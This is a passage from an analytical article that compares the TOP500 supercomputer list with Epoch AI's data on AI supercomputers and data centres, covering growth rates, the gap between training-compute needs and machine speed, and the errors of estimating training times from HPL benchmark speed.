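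Country counts are even less reliable than the total. China had more than 200 machines on the list in 2019. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) reports 30 in June 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 in November, which placed China seventh, far behind the United States with 163. A country's count can fall without any computers being dismantled, because when owners stop submitting new machines, the old ones drop off the list as the entry threshold rises. China's 18 machines are 3.6% of the list by number, but one of them, LineShine, supplies 11% of the total speed.

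China's return has been very limited so far. TOP500 notes that the November 2026 edition brought no other big Chinese system. The edition did include CTyun HPC, a China Telecom cloud platform that uses Chinese processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX. Morgan leaves out entries from this kind of owner.

Estimates of AI capacity give a very different picture of China than the top of the TOP500 does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the AI capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

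### The case for the list

The list's great advantage is its long record, with 68 editions published since June 1993. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in AI computing goes back only to 2022, and it depends on financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often do not publish exact sales.

The list also names each machine, so a researcher who suspects that one entry distorts the trend can remove it and recalculate, as with LineShine above. An estimate of worldwide chip sales does not allow this, because it usually cannot show where a particular chip went.

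The list remains informative about the large public and industrial machines that take part, even when the top ten do not change. In the six months to November 2026, the speed needed for a place in the top 50 rose 12%, to 55.8 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews, while the threshold for the top 100 rose only 4%. Most of the growth was therefore among fairly large machines just below the top ten.

The total is also more useful for measuring past computing capacity than present capacity. Before companies began building very large machines for AI, governments owned most of the world's fastest computers and usually wanted the recognition that came with listing them.

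## Epoch AI's comparison with AI supercomputers and training runs

Because the TOP500 omits most of the machines that train large AI models, Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of such machines, which Epoch AI published in 2025. The dataset includes systems that had AI chips on a single campus and were at least 1% as fast as the leading system of their time, a threshold of about 2,000 H100 equivalents by March 2025. The TOP500 was still one of their main sources, alongside company announcements and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models.

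### What the dataset took from the list

The researchers went through every edition of the list from June 2014 to November 2024. They worked out the number of AI chips in each machine from its core count, as in the calculation for Eagle above. The list usually gives a separate total for accelerator cores, which makes this a simple division. Frontier's entry for 2023, which Benhari and colleagues reproduce, has 8,138,240 accelerator cores, and each of the machine's AMD MI250X chips has 220:

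8,138,240 / 220 = 36,992 chips

Frontier has 37,632 of these chips, so the method misses fewer than 2% of them, probably because some servers weren't used in the benchmark run. Pilz and colleagues also checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

Epoch AI then multiplied the number of chips by each chip's advertised peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so it used the list's hardware descriptions but not its benchmark results. An MI250X has a peak of 383 teraflop/s, which gives Frontier a peak of 14.4 exaflop/s, 12 times its HPL speed in 2023.

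The TOP500 records average power during the benchmark, but the researchers wanted the peak power that a site must be able to supply. For machines with both figures, the peak was about 1.5 times the average, so they multiplied all the list's power figures by 1.5, and then by a factor for cooling and power conversion. Frontier's 22.7 MW in 2023 becomes 22.7 × 1.5 × 1.14 = 39 MW, close to the 40 MW in their results.

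To find private machines, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract names and chip counts from the resulting websites, about 20,000 in all, and checked the results by hand. The full dataset has 825 entries. Removing duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases left 470 for the analysis. The main growth rates come from only 57 of these, which were among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they started operating between 2019 and early 2025.

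The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43% of Meta's H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. It covers government machines much better because governments publish more about them, and using the TOP500 as a source adds to this imbalance. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and their true share was probably higher.

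Low coverage matters less for measuring growth in the largest machines, because missing small machines don't affect that trend. A missing large machine could change it, and Google is the most likely owner of one, since the dataset includes so few of its TPUs.

Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" and has since deprecated it in favour of its Frontier Data Centers database, which relies on satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. The new database started with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now covers 99. By March 2026, it included about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity.

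Epoch AI makes almost no use of the TOP500 in the replacement. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, other databases, social media and the old GPU cluster data as its sources for finding sites. Most machines on the TOP500 are also too small to qualify. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual threshold as roughly 100 MW for the finished site's computing hardware. El Capitan drew 30 MW in its benchmark run, which implies a peak of about 45 MW under the 1.5 rule.

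### How much faster do AI supercomputers grow?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025 (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). The factor was 2.7 for company machines and 1.9 for public ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). They report that the speed of the fastest machine on the TOP500 grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023.

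The figure of 1.45 is doubtful. It is correctly converted from a doubling time of 1.87 years in the paper by Benhari and colleagues (2^(1/1.87) = 1.45), though a footnote in the 2025 study mistakenly gives the result as 2.35. But Benhari and colleagues mention the doubling time while discussing a graph of two series, the No. 1 machine and the average of all 500, and do not make clear which one they mean.

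The No. 1 scores themselves grew faster than 1.45 a year. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) uses the highest Rmax of each year. On that basis, the record rose from 170 gigaflop/s in 1994, on Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, to Frontier's 1.194 exaflop/s in 2023:

(1.194 × 10¹⁸ / 1.70 × 10¹¹)^(1/29) = 1.72

Benhari and colleagues also report growth over four-year periods. Their figures for 2010 to 2022 work out to average annual growth by a factor of 1.66 for the No. 1 machine and 1.48 for all 500, so the 1.87-year doubling time probably describes the average machine in recent years.

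A fairer comparison with AI supercomputers would start in 2019. The TOP500 record rose from Summit's 148.6 petaflop/s that year to El Capitan's 1,742 petaflop/s at the end of 2024, or by a factor of 1.64 a year. This rate depends heavily on the starting year. Because Japan's Fugaku tripled the record in 2020, the record grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year from 2020 to 2024.

At 2.5x a year, AI supercomputers become 244 times faster over six years. TOP500 systems become 9 times faster at the uncorrected rate of 1.45x a year, and 17 times faster at the corrected rate of 1.6x. The correction therefore removes almost half of the apparent gap after six years, but the speed of AI supercomputers relative to TOP500 systems still grows about 15-fold.

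Part of the remaining gap comes from how the two growth rates were calculated. The 2.5 is the slope of a trend line through 57 machines, while the 1.64 compares one record holder with another. Summit allows a like-for-like comparison because in June 2019 it was both No. 1 on the TOP500 and the leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025, the leading AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, with 57 times Summit's 16-bit peak, which is growth by a factor of 2.0 a year. The HPL record grew by a factor of 1.5 a year over the same period. Growth measured from Summit is probably slower than the trend line because Summit was unusually large for its time.

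This comparison still sets peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic against measured speed in 64-bit, but the mismatch made little difference between 2019 and 2025. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 22% of Colossus's and 12.6 times Summit's, and its HPL speed is 11.7 times Summit's. The two measures grew almost equally because Summit's chips already had special units for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The mismatch matters much more if the comparison starts with Titan, the leader in 2012, which had no such units and whose chips were fastest for AI in 32-bit arithmetic. From Titan to Summit, HPL speed rose 8.4-fold, while peak speed in the format best suited to AI rose about 47-fold.

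Colossus was ahead of El Capitan mainly because it had more chips, 200,000 compared with about 44,000. The chips themselves are almost equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues found the same pattern among leading machines. Speed per chip, measured in each chip's fastest number format, grew by a factor of 1.65 a year in company machines and 1.75 in public ones. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.83 a year in company machines but only 1.11 in public ones.

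Energy data support this explanation. The leading AI supercomputers improved their speed per watt by a factor of 1.34 a year, only slightly more than the 1.31 for the best machines on the Green500, a ranking of TOP500 machines by energy efficiency. The AI machines differed in their power demand, which doubled every year.

### Are the machines large enough for the training runs?

Forecasters care about the size of the largest machines partly because it could limit the size of the largest training runs. Training compute is a total number of operations, so comparing it with a machine's speed requires two more numbers: how long the run lasts, and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the machine achieves in practice. Pilz and colleagues assumed a utilisation of 40%:

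required speed = training compute / (duration in seconds × 0.4)

For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.6 times the compute that Meta reported for its model Llama 3.1-405B, would need a peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to finish in 90 days. About 32,500 H100s would provide that.

They applied the formula to the largest known training runs, estimating the duration from a trend where the developer had not given it. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the required speed. The required speed grew by 3.4 a year and the speed of the machines by 3.0, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). (The machines' growth is higher here than the earlier 2.7 because it uses each machine's fastest number format instead of 16-bit throughout.)

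Training compute grew faster than either, by about 4.2x a year, because developers also trained for longer. Training durations grew by 1.4x a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2.

The data are consistent with equal growth rates (p = 0.18), but they don't prove that the rates are equal. Even if the required speed grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and the machines' speed by a factor of 3.0, a tenfold margin would last about 18 years.

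The size of the margin is less certain than its persistence. Developers rarely report which number format they used for training, and an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If a developer trained in 16-bit on a machine made of H100s, a tenfold margin would really be fivefold. The calculation also leaves out the experiments that precede a final training run. However, a run can use more than one machine. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

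A forecaster who had only the TOP500 in 2019 would have reached a very different conclusion, that training runs would outgrow the largest machines by 2022. If the required speed grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and the speed of the largest machine by a factor of 1.6, a tenfold margin disappears in about three years.

### What happens if a forecaster uses HPL speed

The choice of number format affects comparisons between individual machines far more than it affected measured growth between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. Eagle is only 27% faster on HPL, at 561 petaflop/s against 442, but its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, against 4.3 × 10¹⁸ for Fugaku. They call the 8-bit difference almost an order of magnitude, though the ratio is 6.7.

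Like LineShine, Fugaku uses only general-purpose processors. Its 8-bit peak is eight times its 64-bit peak, compared with 34 times for Eagle, which uses H100s.

Even before private companies built the largest machines, the top system on the TOP500 was not always the leading AI supercomputer. When Fugaku took first place in June 2020, it was nearly three times as fast as Summit on HPL. But Summit remained the leading AI supercomputer in Epoch AI's dataset, with peak 16-bit performance about 60% higher than Fugaku's.

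The error becomes serious when someone uses a machine's HPL speed to estimate how long it would take to train a model. Ferreira, in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, gives El Capitan's original HPL speed as 1.742 exaflop/s. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ / (1.742 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400) = 664 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation the same run would take 66 days. The higher HPL result of 1.809 exaflop/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reduces the first estimate only to 640 days.

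The same calculation for four machines gives:

| Machine | HPL speed (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Days at HPL speed | Days at 40% of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 11 | 527 | 263 |
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 44 | 664 | 66 |
| Eagle | 0.561 | 14 | 2,060 | 203 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.2 | 2,620 | 1,350 |

Estimating from HPL speed overstates the run's length by a factor of ten on El Capitan and Eagle, but only by a factor of two on LineShine and Fugaku. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for the number format by multiplying every HPL score by the same factor. LineShine is the fastest of the four on HPL, but Eagle, which has about a quarter of LineShine's HPL speed, would finish the training run two months sooner.

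HPL-MxP gives a much better estimate for El Capitan, whose score of 16.7 exaflop/s means the run would take 69 days. LineShine's score of 7.92 exaflop/s gives 146 days, well below the table's 263, because LineShine reached about 72% of its 16-bit peak on that benchmark. Solving equations in 16-bit arithmetic is simpler than training a model, so the table's estimate is probably more realistic.

The 40% utilisation figure is only a typical value, and nobody has shown that LineShine or Fugaku could reach it in a large training run. Utilisation depends heavily on software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical speed. El Capitan uses a closely related AMD chip. If El Capitan reached only 20% utilisation, the run would take 133 days, which is still a fifth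 of the HPL estimate.

Another easy mistake is to apply the 40% to HPL speed, which is already measured. Making both mistakes for El Capitan would give 1,660 days, 25 times the correct figure.

### The forecast for June 2026

Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends forward from Colossus in March 2025. For June 2026, they projected a leading AI supercomputer with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 300,000 chips and a power demand of 600 MW.

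Epoch AI estimates that the largest site on 28 May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000 H100-equivalents, 52% more than projected. It expected Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, to reach 820,000 on 21 June, which would be 64% more than projected.

Some of the shortfall comes from the arithmetic. Multiplying Colossus's 200,000 H100-equivalents by 2.5 gives 500,000, but that covers only one year of growth, and June 2026 was 15 months away. Over 15 months, the trend gives about 630,000, and the two estimates are only 21% and 30% above that.

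The definitions also differ. In the 2025 study, an AI supercomputer had to be on one campus. Epoch AI now counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them, so a data centre may be larger than any single machine inside it. The newer database defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, while the projection used 16-bit speed. This should matter less, because many current AI chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

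The gap has since widened. By late November 2026, the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had 1.475 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 980,000 under the 2025 trend. Its power demand was also above the trend, which gives about 1.0 GW including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2 needs 1.25 GW, or about 1.7 GW with its default allowance for cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI expects its hardware power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

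According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (a factor of 3.3 a year). From March 2025 to November 2026, that record rose more than sevenfold, while the HPL record rose 26%. El Capitan had 22% of the AI capacity of the largest known private machine in March 2025, and about 3% of the capacity of the largest private site in November 2026.
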